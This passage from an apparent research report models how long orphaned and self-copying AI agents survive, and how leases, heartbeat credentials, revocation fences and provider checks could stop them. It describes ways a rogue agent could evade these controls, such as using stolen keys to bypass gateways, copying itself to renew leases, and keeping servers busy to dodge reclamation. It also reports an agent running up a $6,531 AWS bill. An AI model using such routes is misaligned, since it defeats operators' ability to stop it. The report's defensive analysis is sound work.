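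$$T = \min(d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_n)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the times left on the dependencies the agent cannot work without. The summariser's chat channel does not count. A key that never expires has an infinite $d$.

Suppose the engineer set up the weekly summariser on 1 January 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an API key with no expiry date and a payment card valid until the end of August 2028. Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026, so the agent lasted 11 months. If the card had expired a year earlier, the agent would still have lasted 11 months, because shortening a dependency's life matters only if that dependency then ends first. But if the engineer had added a fallback model with no retirement date, the agent could have run until the card expired, after 32 months.

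### Random events

Many lapses have no date that anyone could know in advance. A colleague replaces a shared key, or a service renames a field. Suppose that events of one type happen at an average rate of $r$ a year, and that the agent gets through each one with probability $p$, because it renews its access or something else does. Then a fraction $1-p$ of those events stop it. Adding up the types gives the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an agent that is still working stops:

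$$h = r_1(1-p_1) + r_2(1-p_2) + \cdots$$

If the events are independent and the hazard rate $h$ is constant, the chance that the agent is still working after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, and its mean lifespan is $1/h$. Half of such agents stop working before they reach 69% of the mean lifespan, and a few last several times the mean.

Take an invented agent that faces four credential events, two API changes and one platform event a year, each of which would stop it without renewal. If it can renew nothing, its hazard rate is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 a year, and its mean lifespan is a seventh of a year, or 52 days. If it gets through 90% of the credential events and 80% of the others, the hazard rate is

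$$h = 4(0.1) + 2(0.2) + 1(0.2) = 1$$

and the mean lifespan is one year. The table varies these assumptions.

| Invented case | Hazard rate per year | Mean lifespan | Still working after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No renewal | 7 | 52 days | 0.1% |
| Success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 1 year | 37% |
| The same, with eight credential events | 1.4 | 261 days | 25% |
| The same, with automatic credential renewal | 0.6 | 20 months | 55% |
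| Success rate of 0.99 throughout | 0.07 | 14 years | 93% |

Doubling the number of credential events cuts the one-year lifespan by more than three months. But if software renews the credentials without fail, the first term of the sum is zero no matter how many events there are each year.

Very small differences in skill can greatly change how long a capable agent lasts. An agent with a success rate of 0.98 throughout lasts about seven years on average, half as long as one with a rate of 0.99. On a test with 203 tasks, like the one Luo and colleagues used for library upgrades, the two agents would differ by about two failures, and no existing test could distinguish them.

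A credential that only a person can renew puts a fixed date back into the calculation. If it lasts $c$ years and nobody renews it, the agent stops at $c$ or at the first random event it can't handle, whichever comes first, and the mean lifespan becomes

$$\frac{1 - e^{-hc}}{h}$$

With a 90-day term, no agent lasts more than 90 days. The mean lifespan falls from 52 days to 43 for the agent that can renew nothing, from a year to 80 days for the moderately capable one, and from 14 years to 89 days for the most capable. The term most shortens the lifespan of agents that are best at renewing everything else, provided they can't get round it by finding another credential.

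### Why the remaining agents are the durable ones

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents with a hazard rate of 7 a year and 1,000 with a rate of 0.07, and nobody maintains any of them.

| Time | Fragile agents left | Durable agents left | Average hazard rate of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 174 | 983 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 30 | 966 | 0.28 |
| 1 year | 1 | 932 | 0.08 |

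After a year, 99.9% of the survivors are durable. The average failure rate has fallen to about a fiftieth of its initial value, although no individual agent has become more reliable. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) shows that when two groups each fail at a constant rate, the failure rate of the mixture falls over time towards the lower of the two. GitGuardian's leaked keys fit this pattern, since most failures came early.

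The mean lifespan of these 2,000 agents is about seven years, yet half of them stop within six months, so a single average describes the population badly. An auditor who counted only the running agents would also overestimate the share of durable agents the company had created. If the company set up ten agents of each kind every year, then after five years the auditor would find about 42 durable agents and one or two fragile ones. Surveys of forgotten agents have the same bias toward durable agents.

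### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

The best-known argument for a constant hazard rate in AI agents concerns their performance on tasks. METR had measured how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, defining length as the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it completes half of the one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of the two-hour tasks.

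The model also predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 80% length at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length, which means agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

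Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter $k$. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

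That conclusion may itself result from selection among survivors. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, most attempts at the hard ones fail early and the overall hazard rate appears to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish between the two explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, however much the tasks differ. If the rate falls within a task, the single run with the same chance of success would be on a task longer than two hours.

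Zhao found no model for which the repeated runs clearly showed a falling failure rate. In the older of METR's two data releases, the runs for the five most capable models suggested a rising rate, as if mistakes compound. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the runs are independent and that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

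None of this shows how long an orphaned agent will last in calendar time. Ord's half-life measures how much work an agent can do before it makes a fatal mistake, but a payment card expires on the same date no matter how much work the agent has done.

Two studies follow agents over calendar time, and in both the rate of loss falls over time. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the histories of GitHub repositories and found 6,345 with automated jobs that call a coding agent. About 10% of these repositories had dropped their agents within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. The hazard rate was therefore about 1.3 a year in the first month, 0.7 over the next two months and 0.5 over the remaining nine. If the first month's rate had continued, 72% would have dropped their agents within the year.

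These figures count files that people deleted, though, so they don't measure how long a setup lasts when left alone. The study also excluded repositories with no changes in the past year, where an orphaned agent is most likely to be. It is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for how long agents last, and the slowdown could again come from mixing fragile setups with durable ones.

The other study covers Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between each account's first and last visible action over the first 12 days. Of 15,082 accounts, 41% were still active after an hour, 24% after a day and 13% after three days. The rate of loss fell over time, since losing 59% every hour would have left no accounts active by the next day. But an agent may still be running after its account goes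 silent, 46% of the accounts acted only once, and those that joined near the end could not be observed for long. Some accounts may also have belonged to people.

The shape parameter $k$ matters most for the longest-lived agents. Suppose the mean lifespan is one year and $k$ is 0.6, a value taken from the task results for illustration. Half of the agents would stop within 132 days, compared with 253 days at a constant failure rate, but 3.5% would still be running after five years, compared with 0.7%. Someone who assumed a constant rate would expect too few early failures and underestimate the number of agents that last five years by four-fifths.

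The hazard model also leaves out failures that happen without any outside change. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test that runs agents through weeks of replayed events, describes a Claude Haiku agent assigned to produce a daily digest. Its credentials and model worked throughout, but after a normal first week it slept for three weeks, then tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day.

### When copies outrun their losses

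Qu and colleagues write their condition for the survival of a lineage of copies as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which each running copy produces new ones, and the right side is the rate at which each copy stops. The right side is meant to represent deliberate shutdowns, but if nobody acts against the agent, its ordinary hazard rate is used instead. In the invented example, copies with a mean lifespan of a year would each have to produce slightly more than one successor a year. Copies that could not renew anything would each need to produce more than seven.

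*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models populations of agents whose credentials expire at a constant rate. It counts a copy as part of the population only once the copy can help to produce others. When BobClaw puts its files on a new server but the copy has no login for an AI model, the population is still one.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival, because a small population can die out through bad luck. Suppose each copy produces 0.3 new copies a month and stops at a rate of 0.2 a month. With one copy running, the next event is a loss with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and a new copy with probability 0.6. Call the chance that a single copy's lineage dies out $q$. After a loss it has died out already. After a successful copy there are two lineages, and both have to die out, which has probability $q^2$. So

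$$q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller is the right one when copies appear faster than they stop. In general, $n$ independent copies all die out with probability

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^n$$

The chance that all copies and their descendants eventually die out is 0.67 starting from one copy and 0.13 starting from five. If the takedown rate equals or exceeds the spawn rate, extinction is certain for any number of copies, as *Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* shows for the equivalent infection model.

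Epidemiologists use this formula to judge whether a few cases of a disease will start an epidemic. It assumes that the chains of infection from different patients are independent (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*). That is often reasonable for people who catch a virus in different towns, but much less so for copies of one program that share a key, a payment account and a model.

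### Events that strike every copy

Suppose that five copies use the same stolen key, and that there is a 30% chance that its owner revokes it on the first day and stops them all. The chance of extinction is then

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.13 = 0.39$$

which is three times what the formula for independent copies gives. With 100 copies, that formula puts the chance of extinction at practically zero, but the true figure is still 30%. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Extra copies protect against separate accidents, but not against an event that reaches all of them.

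Shared events can also recur. Machado, Roldán-Correa and Schinazi (2015), in *Colonization and Collapse*, describe a colony whose members multiply and die as before, but which also suffers catastrophes at rate $a$. Each member survives a catastrophe with probability $s$. The colony can last indefinitely only if

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} - \lambda_{\text{takedown}} > a \ln\frac{1}{s}$$

With the same monthly rates of 0.3 and 0.2, and a shared event twice a year on average, $s$ has to exceed 0.55. The population grows by a factor of about 1.8 in six months, the average time between events, so an event that leaves less than 55% of the copies removes more than the growth added. If no copy can survive the event, as when every copy depends on a hosted model that its provider retires, the right side is infinite and extinction is certain however fast the copies multiply.

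Spreading out makes survival easier. Machado and colleagues compare the single colony with one whose survivors each start a new colony that has its own catastrophes. With the same numbers, $s$ then has to exceed only 0.40. They note that this was not obvious, since ten colonies suffer ten times as many catastrophes and a small colony is easier to wipe out. Agents would do the equivalent if each surviving copy moved to a different provider with its own retirement dates and billing.

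Some shared events are visible in the GitHub histories. According to Ogenrwot and colleagues, 33 Pulumi repositories removed their Copilot setup files together, and 32 repositories of packages for the programming language R dropped their agents on 13 September 2026. Treating those 65 removals as independent would make the estimated hazard rate seem far more certain than it is.

Copies can also help one another. In the model that Crawley and Tanaka propose, agents pool their discoveries when they try to break into new computers, so a larger group succeeds more often. The population therefore grows if it is above a critical size and shrinks if it is below it. In their illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses, and the critical size is about 463 agents. If losses rose by a quarter, for example because credentials expired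 faster, the same formula would give a critical size of about 2,900. The increase is so large because the illustration assumes that each doubling of the group reduces failures by only 2.4%. Nobody has measured that figure for this kind of task, and Crawley and Tanaka do not say whether any real population is near its critical size.

### Which inputs are measurements and which are guesses

| Input | Nearest measurement | Still a guess |
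|---|---|---|
| Rate of credential events | Providers' published lifetimes; about one in twelve older leaked keys failed in a year | Which credentials a typical agent holds |
| Rate of API events | Most of ten hosted models lasted 12 to 20 months | How many other changes would break a given agent |
| Rate of platform events | Published end-of-support dates, which rarely stop a program | The rate itself |
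| Renewal success | Scores on code repair and simulated sign-ups | Success when nobody tells the agent what has failed |
| Shape of the hazard rate | Removal of agents from active GitHub repositories | The shape for agents that nobody maintains |
| Spawn and takedown rates | None over a long period | Both rates |
| Share of copies that survive a shared event | None | The share |

The measured inputs allow a rough estimate for one common kind of orphaned agent. Suppose it has four essential keys with no expiry dates, and each fails as often as GitGuardian's older leaked keys, about 0.09 times a year. Their combined hazard rate is about 0.35 a year, far below the four credential events in the invented example. If the agent also depends on a hosted model with 16 months left and has no fallback, its mean lifespan is about 13 months. If it instead uses an alias that always leads to a compatible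 model, its mean lifespan is nearly three years. Both estimates are probably too high because they leave out billing, other API changes and the agent's own mistakes. However, keys that never leaked may last longer than those in GitGuardian's sample.

A direct measurement would be fairly cheap. A company could set up a few hundred ordinary agents on test accounts, leave them alone, and record when and why each one stopped. Including several identical agents of each type would help show whether an agent's hazard rate falls over time or some types just fail sooner than others, much as repeated runs of the same task do. The agents would need different starting dates and separate accounts, or a single model retirement could end most of the experiment in one day.

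## Credentials that lapse without a live supervisor

An operator can stop an orphaned agent by revoking its credentials, but only if somebody remembers that the agent exists. Alternatively, the credentials can be set to expire unless a supervisor keeps renewing them. This limits even very capable agents, as the earlier example of a 90-day credential showed.

### Leases

A *lease* is a permission that lasts for a fixed term and ends unless somebody renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed using them for computers that share files. Each computer keeps local copies of the files it uses, and these go out of date if somebody changes the originals on the server. In their system, a lease is the server's promise that nobody will change a file during the term without the leaseholder's approval.

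Gray and Cheriton give the example of a workstation that runs a typesetting program under a 10-second lease:

1. The workstation fetches the program from the server and receives a lease with it.
2. Five seconds later, it runs the program again from its own copy without contacting the server.
3. After ten seconds the lease has expired, so the workstation has to ask for an extension before it can use its copy again.
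4. If somebody installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change.

The workstation's rights end at a time already stored on both machines, so the server doesn't have to contact the missing workstation or check whether it is still running. A company that has lost track of an agent could rely on the same rule.

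If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease that the server considers expired. The opposite errors only end leases early. So, as with certificates, the service that receives the agent's requests has to check the lease against its own clock, which the agent can't change.

Machines can renew leases often with little extra work. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, 10-second leases put 4.5% more load on the server than leases that never expired. They also noted that a computer set to extend its leases in advance keeps doing so while idle. A lease therefore limits an orphaned agent's lifespan only if renewal requires something the agent lacks, such as a supervisor's decision.

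### How long permission outlasts supervision

Suppose a supervisor renews an agent's lease each time it runs out, and then leaves at a random moment. The time left on the lease is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full term $T$, so the agent keeps its permission for $T/2$ on average and $T$ at most. With a 30-day lease, the weekly summariser would keep its access for 15 days on average and send about two more summaries, compared with the earlier estimate of about 13 months for a similar agent without a lease.

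Renewing early lengthens these periods. If the supervisor grants a fresh term $T$ every $R$ days, the average becomes

$$T - \frac{R}{2}$$

so a 30-day lease renewed every 20 days outlasts supervision by 20 days on average. Departures are not always random, either. An engineer who renews everything on the last day of work, as a favour to colleagues, leaves the agent with the full 30 days.

All these figures apply only if the agent loses its entire authority when the lease lapses. A key that works without the lease could keep the agent running for years.

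### Heartbeat credentials

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal from a supervisor or controller that keeps a permission active; if the signal stops, the permission lapses. (OpenClaw's heartbeat is a different feature, which wakes an agent for periodic checks.) *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea to agents that create other agents. In its motivating example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. The operator sees that the assistant is introducing security flaws and shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep changing code until their one-hour access tokens expire.

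In Deochake's design, the parent agent sends the heartbeat:

1. The parent derives a key for each child from its own keys and issues the child a credential tied to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current time interval and sends the result to its children.
3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
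4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child signed the reply.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can run these checks even if it loses contact with the company's login system. When the parent stops, its children's last heartbeats soon become too old, and the children cannot forge new ones without the parent's private key. The parent can also cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats.

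The longest time a child can keep its access after the parent stops is

$$W_z \leq W_{\max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the greatest age the service accepts, $\Delta_h$ is the interval between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the clocks. With values of 30 seconds, 10 seconds and 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds.

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40, and 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8 with more frequent heartbeats. In one stress test, an agent two levels below the parent lost access after 8.16 seconds. This is slightly over the stated limit of 8, but Deochake counts the test as a pass.

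Another test used five workers on GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake killed their parent, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens still had nearly an hour left. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none, so even a short delay leaves a fast agent time to do damage. A worker that received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed.

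The checks take little time or bandwidth. A full authentication took 0.26 milliseconds in the faster of two implementations, and the scheme added 0.71% to the time agents needed for five coding tasks. Sending heartbeats to 1,000 children takes about 16 kilobytes a second. Deochake ran the tests on one workstation with simulated network delays, so the results don't show how reliably heartbeats would reach agents across real data centres.

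Stolen credentials also lapse, unless the thief has the parent's signing key. In a simulation, a thief who had copied a child's key and its latest heartbeat lost access 13 seconds after the parent stopped. A thief with the parent's signing key could produce heartbeats until every service rejected that key, so Deochake recommends keeping it in secure hardware.

The main weakness for orphaned agents is that the heartbeat comes from a program, so it shows that the parent is running but not that anyone is watching it. If the engineer forgets a parent agent, it will keep sending heartbeats for its children for as long as it runs. The weekly summariser has no parent. An operator could guard against a forgotten parent by putting it on a 30-day lease that a named person has to renew. If the hardware holding the parent's key stopped signing when the lease ended, the children would lose their access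 within about 40 seconds.

### Comparison with short-lived tokens

Deochake describes the scheme as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, comparing its 40 seconds with the hour that an OAuth token lasts. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold. Both comparisons assume that an operator has stopped the parent. If nobody does, who can renew a credential matters more than how long it lasts.

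| Arrangement | What renews it | Longest access after the last person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token with a refresh token | The agent's own software | No limit while the authorisation lasts |
| Heartbeat credential | The parent agent | No limit while the parent runs |
| 30-day lease | A named person | 30 days |
| 30-day lease for the parent, heartbeats for its children | A named person, then the parent | 30 days and about 40 seconds |

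### Work that continues after the credential is gone

An agent can leave work behind that no longer needs its credential. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an abstract counterexample to the idea that revoking a token and stopping a process are enough. To make it concrete, suppose an agent that buys office equipment reserves 200 laptops with a supplier. It then puts a message in a queue, telling a separate ordering program to confirm the purchase. The company now shuts the agent down:

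1. It sends a cancellation request, and the system acknowledges it.
2. It revokes the agent's token.
3. It confirms that the agent's process has exited.
4. The ordering program reads the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

The company still bought 200 laptops, even though every step of the shutdown appeared to succeed. The queue had accepted the message while the agent's permission was valid, and the ordering program logs in with its own credential.

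A lease has the same gap. If the agent can queue work until the lease term $T$ ends, and the queue can hold a job for a time $D$, the last effect can come as late as $T + D$ after supervision ends. With a 30-day lease and a job scheduled 90 days ahead, that is 120 days. If the agent has set up a weekly job, the effects have no end date.

Deleting the ordering program would prevent the purchase, but the finance department may use the same program for its own orders. Zhu and Wang's remedy ends the agent's authority without stopping other people's work:

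1. A central ledger retires the agent's permission, so nobody can issue or delegate new authority under it.
2. Every service where the agent's work could take effect installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any later action relying on the retired permission. The laptop purchase would fail here.
3. Each service accounts for the work that was outstanding. It issues a receipt for every action it had already accepted before the fence.
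4. A coordinator matches each message between services with a record of what happened to it. Without this step, two services could both report that they had no work left while a message was travelling between them.
5. A job that somebody else has independently authorised can continue, but only after a fresh decision moves it to that person's permission.

A verifier then returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the retired permission can cause no new effects, "not quiescent" means something is known to be open, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. Waiting does not turn a missing answer into a quiescent verdict. The fence doesn't undo earlier actions, so if the supplier had confirmed the order before the fence was in place, the laptops would still arrive.

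Zhu and Wang tested their program on 17 cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. The most useful cases gave the same kind of already scheduled job to three forms of shutdown:

| Shutdown | Late effects |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Permission retired, no fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Permission retired and fence installed | Rejected in 2 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its records before the shutdown. These results are good evidence that the fence itself blocks the late job. But the tests ran locally, with harmless records in place of real purchases, so the result of 17 out of 17 shows that the program follows its specification and is little evidence of how the method would perform with real suppliers and queues. Zhu and Wang measured the failure of cancellation, but they did not test their claim that revoking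 a token or stopping a process is also insufficient, which they argued from definitions.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a more realistic test of revocation on 16 rented servers, eight of which were gateways that passed agents' calls on to tools. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked one of them from passing it on. In every round of the test, 112 of the 225 calls then took effect. The blocked receiver's gateways handled exactly those 112 calls, so the figure reflects the set-up, not a natural failure rate. The test shows that a company can receive every acknowledgement it expects while half its gateways still accept the agent. Gateways that required a recent heartbeat would have refused the calls even without receiving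 the revocation.

### Services that nobody can certify as stopped

Zhu and Wang also prove a limit on what any shutdown procedure can establish. If the laptop supplier offers no list of outstanding orders and no way to block them, it may have already discarded the reservation, or it may confirm the order tomorrow. The company has the same evidence in both cases, so a verifier that certified the first as stopped would wrongly certify the second too, and the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

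An expiry date that the supplier reliably enforces would solve the problem. If its reservations lapsed after 48 hours, the company could wait two days and be sure they had ended, just as the file server waits for a lease to run out. An agent that works through ordinary websites probably uses many services that offer no full list, fence or expiry date, so its operator could stop the agent and never be able to confirm that its work had stopped.

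### Shared agents and copies

Deochake's design gives each agent one parent, but real workflows often share agents. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them contained an agent with more than one authoriser. If one authoriser withdraws, the shared agent should lose its permission only if no other valid chain of authorisation reaches it. When Liu and colleagues replayed the workflows, a simpler rule that cuts off everything below the withdrawn link would have wrongly stopped shared agents in 320 cases. If a chain crosses into another organisation, a search limited to the first organisation's records misses the agents there, which then keep permissions they should have lost.

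Simultaneous departures can leave an agent running when nobody authorises it any longer. Suppose the sales manager and the marketing manager both authorise the same agent and leave on the same day. A system that processes each departure separately finds the other manager's authorisation each time and leaves the agent running. To avoid this, the system has to remove both authorisations before it checks whether any remain. If the authorisations are leases, the agent stops anyway when the later one expires.

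Copying an agent raises a similar difficulty. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two successors, which can spend 200 between them if each inherits the full permission. An offline copy may also keep a stored permission and present it after somebody has revoked the original. Zhu and Wang would divide the permission among the successors and treat an agent restored from a backup as a new one that needs a new authorization decision.

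A lease must also keep its original end date when an agent copies itself. If every copy started a fresh 30-day term, BobClaw could run forever by copying itself on day 29 of each term. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) prohibits this kind of extension by requiring that a credential passed from one agent to another expire no later than the credential it came from.

### Approval without review

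Supervisors may renew leases without checking what the agent does. A supervisor with 50 agents on one-day leases would receive 18,250 renewal requests a year, and would soon approve them by habit or write a script to do it. With the script, the lease would work like a refresh token again, renewing without human review. With 90-day leases, the same supervisor would receive about 200 requests a year. Short leases also take up staff time and can cause outages.

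Even careless approval needs an approver. When the engineer leaves and nobody takes over the requests, the lease ends, so this objection has less force for truly orphaned agents. It is more serious for an agent that still has an owner but no longer has a purpose. Suppose the owner approves each request without looking with probability $a$, and otherwise notices that nobody needs the agent and refuses. The agent then outlasts its usefulness by an average of

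$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{aT}{1-a}$$

The first term is the wait for the next renewal date, and the second is the time that careless approvals add. With a 30-day lease, the average is 15 days if the owner always looks, 45 days if the owner looks half the time, and 285 days if the owner looks at one request in ten. With a 90-day lease and an owner who always looks, it is 45 days. A careful quarterly review therefore works far better than a careless monthly one. The formula probably underestimates the average for careless owners, because it treats each approval as a separate decision, while someone who has approved ten requests by habit will probably approve the eleventh. Nobody seems to have measured $a$ for agents' credentials.

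Operators can make the review more meaningful by showing the owner the agent's recent actions and asking what the agent is for. They also have to prevent the agent from approving its own renewal. The weekly summariser reads a mailbox, and a capable agent could click on a renewal link that arrives there. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) avoids this by having a person sign a *mandate* with a passkey, a login key unlocked on their own device. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use and has an end date, and risky actions need a separate signature. Ganesan has not built the full system, and its threat model leaves out people who knowingly approve harmful actions. The passkey proves who approved the renewal, but not that they read the mandate.

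### Services that do not check

Deochake estimates that adding heartbeats takes 14 to 18 lines of code in common agent frameworks, but a lapsed lease has no effect on a service that doesn't check it. Most tools are far from making such checks. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

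Far fewer services need to check an agent's lease to stop the agent than to control everything it does. Checking the lease when the agent calls its model could be enough, even if the mailbox and the repository never check it. An operator can do this without the model provider's help by keeping the provider's API key in its own gateway, giving the agent a lease on the gateway, and refusing requests once the lease ends. Ganesan proposes something similar for services that support no newer method, in which a broker obtains the old-style token and never shows it to the model.

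The gateway works only if the agent has no other route to a model. An orphaned agent will usually keep using the route the engineer gave it, but a rogue agent that finds a stolen key can bypass the gateway, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in bypassed access controls with other people's credentials. Leases therefore work much better against orphaned agents than against rogue ones.

### Standards work in 2026

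Standards bodies are working on identities and permissions for agents, but most of the work is at an early stage. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to seek comments on a possible project demonstrating how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST followed it with a series of blog posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers, but these address theft, whereas an orphaned agent uses a token that its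 owner gave it.

Proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) are more specific. A draft from July 2026 describes how people could delegate limited credentials to agents, and how revoking a credential would also revoke those delegated from it, in real time. It builds on existing OAuth standards and defines no new token format, which should make it easier to adopt. Deochake notes that another draft, whose contributors include AWS and OpenAI staff, relies on a login server that services can reach. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so none of these has the status of a standard. Drafts also expire after six months unless renewed, and the March version of Yakung's protocol lapsed on 27 September 2026.

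The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in across services, is closer to a working system. Its Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify another of security events, such as the end of a user's session. Keycloak, an open-source login server, includes an experimental version, which Liu and colleagues used to send the revocations in their gateway test. Ganesan's design would also destroy an agent's keys when one of these signals arrived.

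Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep those actions within what the person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

Shared signals are the opposite of a heartbeat, because an agent keeps its access until a message arrives. A company could send one automatically when it closes a departing engineer's account, but that would miss agents that use shared service accounts.

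## What cloud and model providers can do

A lease protects only against agents that someone remembered to put under one. Cloud and model providers deal with every agent on their systems, including those whose owners have forgotten them, and they have at least nine ways to make those agents stop sooner.

| Option | Trigger | In use today | Orphaned agent | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaiming idle machines | Low activity for a set period | On some free services | Stops if it is mostly quiet | Keeps the machine busy |
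| Confirmation by the account owner | A date, such as once a year | Rare | Stops if nobody answers | Answers, or uses an account whose owner does |
| Payment checks | A failed charge or a spending limit | Common | Stops when the card fails | Pays, or spends someone else's money |
| Identity checks | Opening an account | At some providers | Unaffected | Needs a forgery, a helper or a stolen account |
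| Model keys that expire by default | A fixed age | Rare | Stops on the expiry date | Has to find a new key each term |
| Closing inactive accounts | No use for a set period | Some consumer accounts | Stops only if API requests don't count as use | Logs in |
| Limits on agent programs | The program sending the request | Anthropic, 2026 | Stops if it relies on a subscription | Disguises itself or changes provider |
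| Detecting agents with no person | Patterns in traffic and logins | Mostly a proposal | Stops if someone acts on the alert | Hides in other traffic |
| Faster model retirement | A date | Only as ordinary retirement | Stops unless redirected | Changes model |

### Idle machines and absent owners

A cloud company can reclaim a server that sits almost idle. Oracle has a rule allowing this on its free tier, which eggsyntax's *Personality Self-Replicators* lists, along with Render and Hugging Face's Spaces, as a place where an agent could run without paying. Reclaiming a free server saves the host money. A host has less reason to reclaim a paid one, since DigitalOcean, for example, earns about $6 a month from the weekly summariser whether the agent works or not.

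Suppose a host reclaims any server that is idle for 95% of a week. An agent could work for eight hours a week and still lose its server, so the rule would stop the summariser. But it would miss an orphaned agent that works all day, which can do more damage. A rogue agent could also evade the rule by running a pointless calculation, at no extra cost on a server with a flat monthly price.

A cloud host could put a lease on the account by asking its owner to confirm once a year that each server is still needed, which would reach busy agents as well as idle ones. If the owner did not reply, the host could power the server down first and delete it months later, in case the owner was only slow to respond. The host would have to ask about each server or project separately, because a single confirmation for a company's whole account would also renew every forgotten server in it. As with other leases,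 the host would have to make sure that the agent could not renew the lease itself.

### Payment checks

Providers already check whether a payment clears, but that doesn't limit what an agent can spend. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator had asked it to scan a hobbyist network. In May 2026 the agent rented five AWS servers with 48 virtual processors each, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. It ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations.

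The charges averaged $272 an hour, so a $50 limit would have stopped the agent in about 11 minutes if AWS had counted them as they arose. The same limit would never affect the summariser, and cheap agents like it can run until the card expires. A provider could stop abandoned ones sooner by requiring the cardholder to reapprove the recurring charge each year, which is a form of owner confirmation. A rogue agent with its own money would pass any check that requires only that the payment clears.

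### Identity checks and the US proposal

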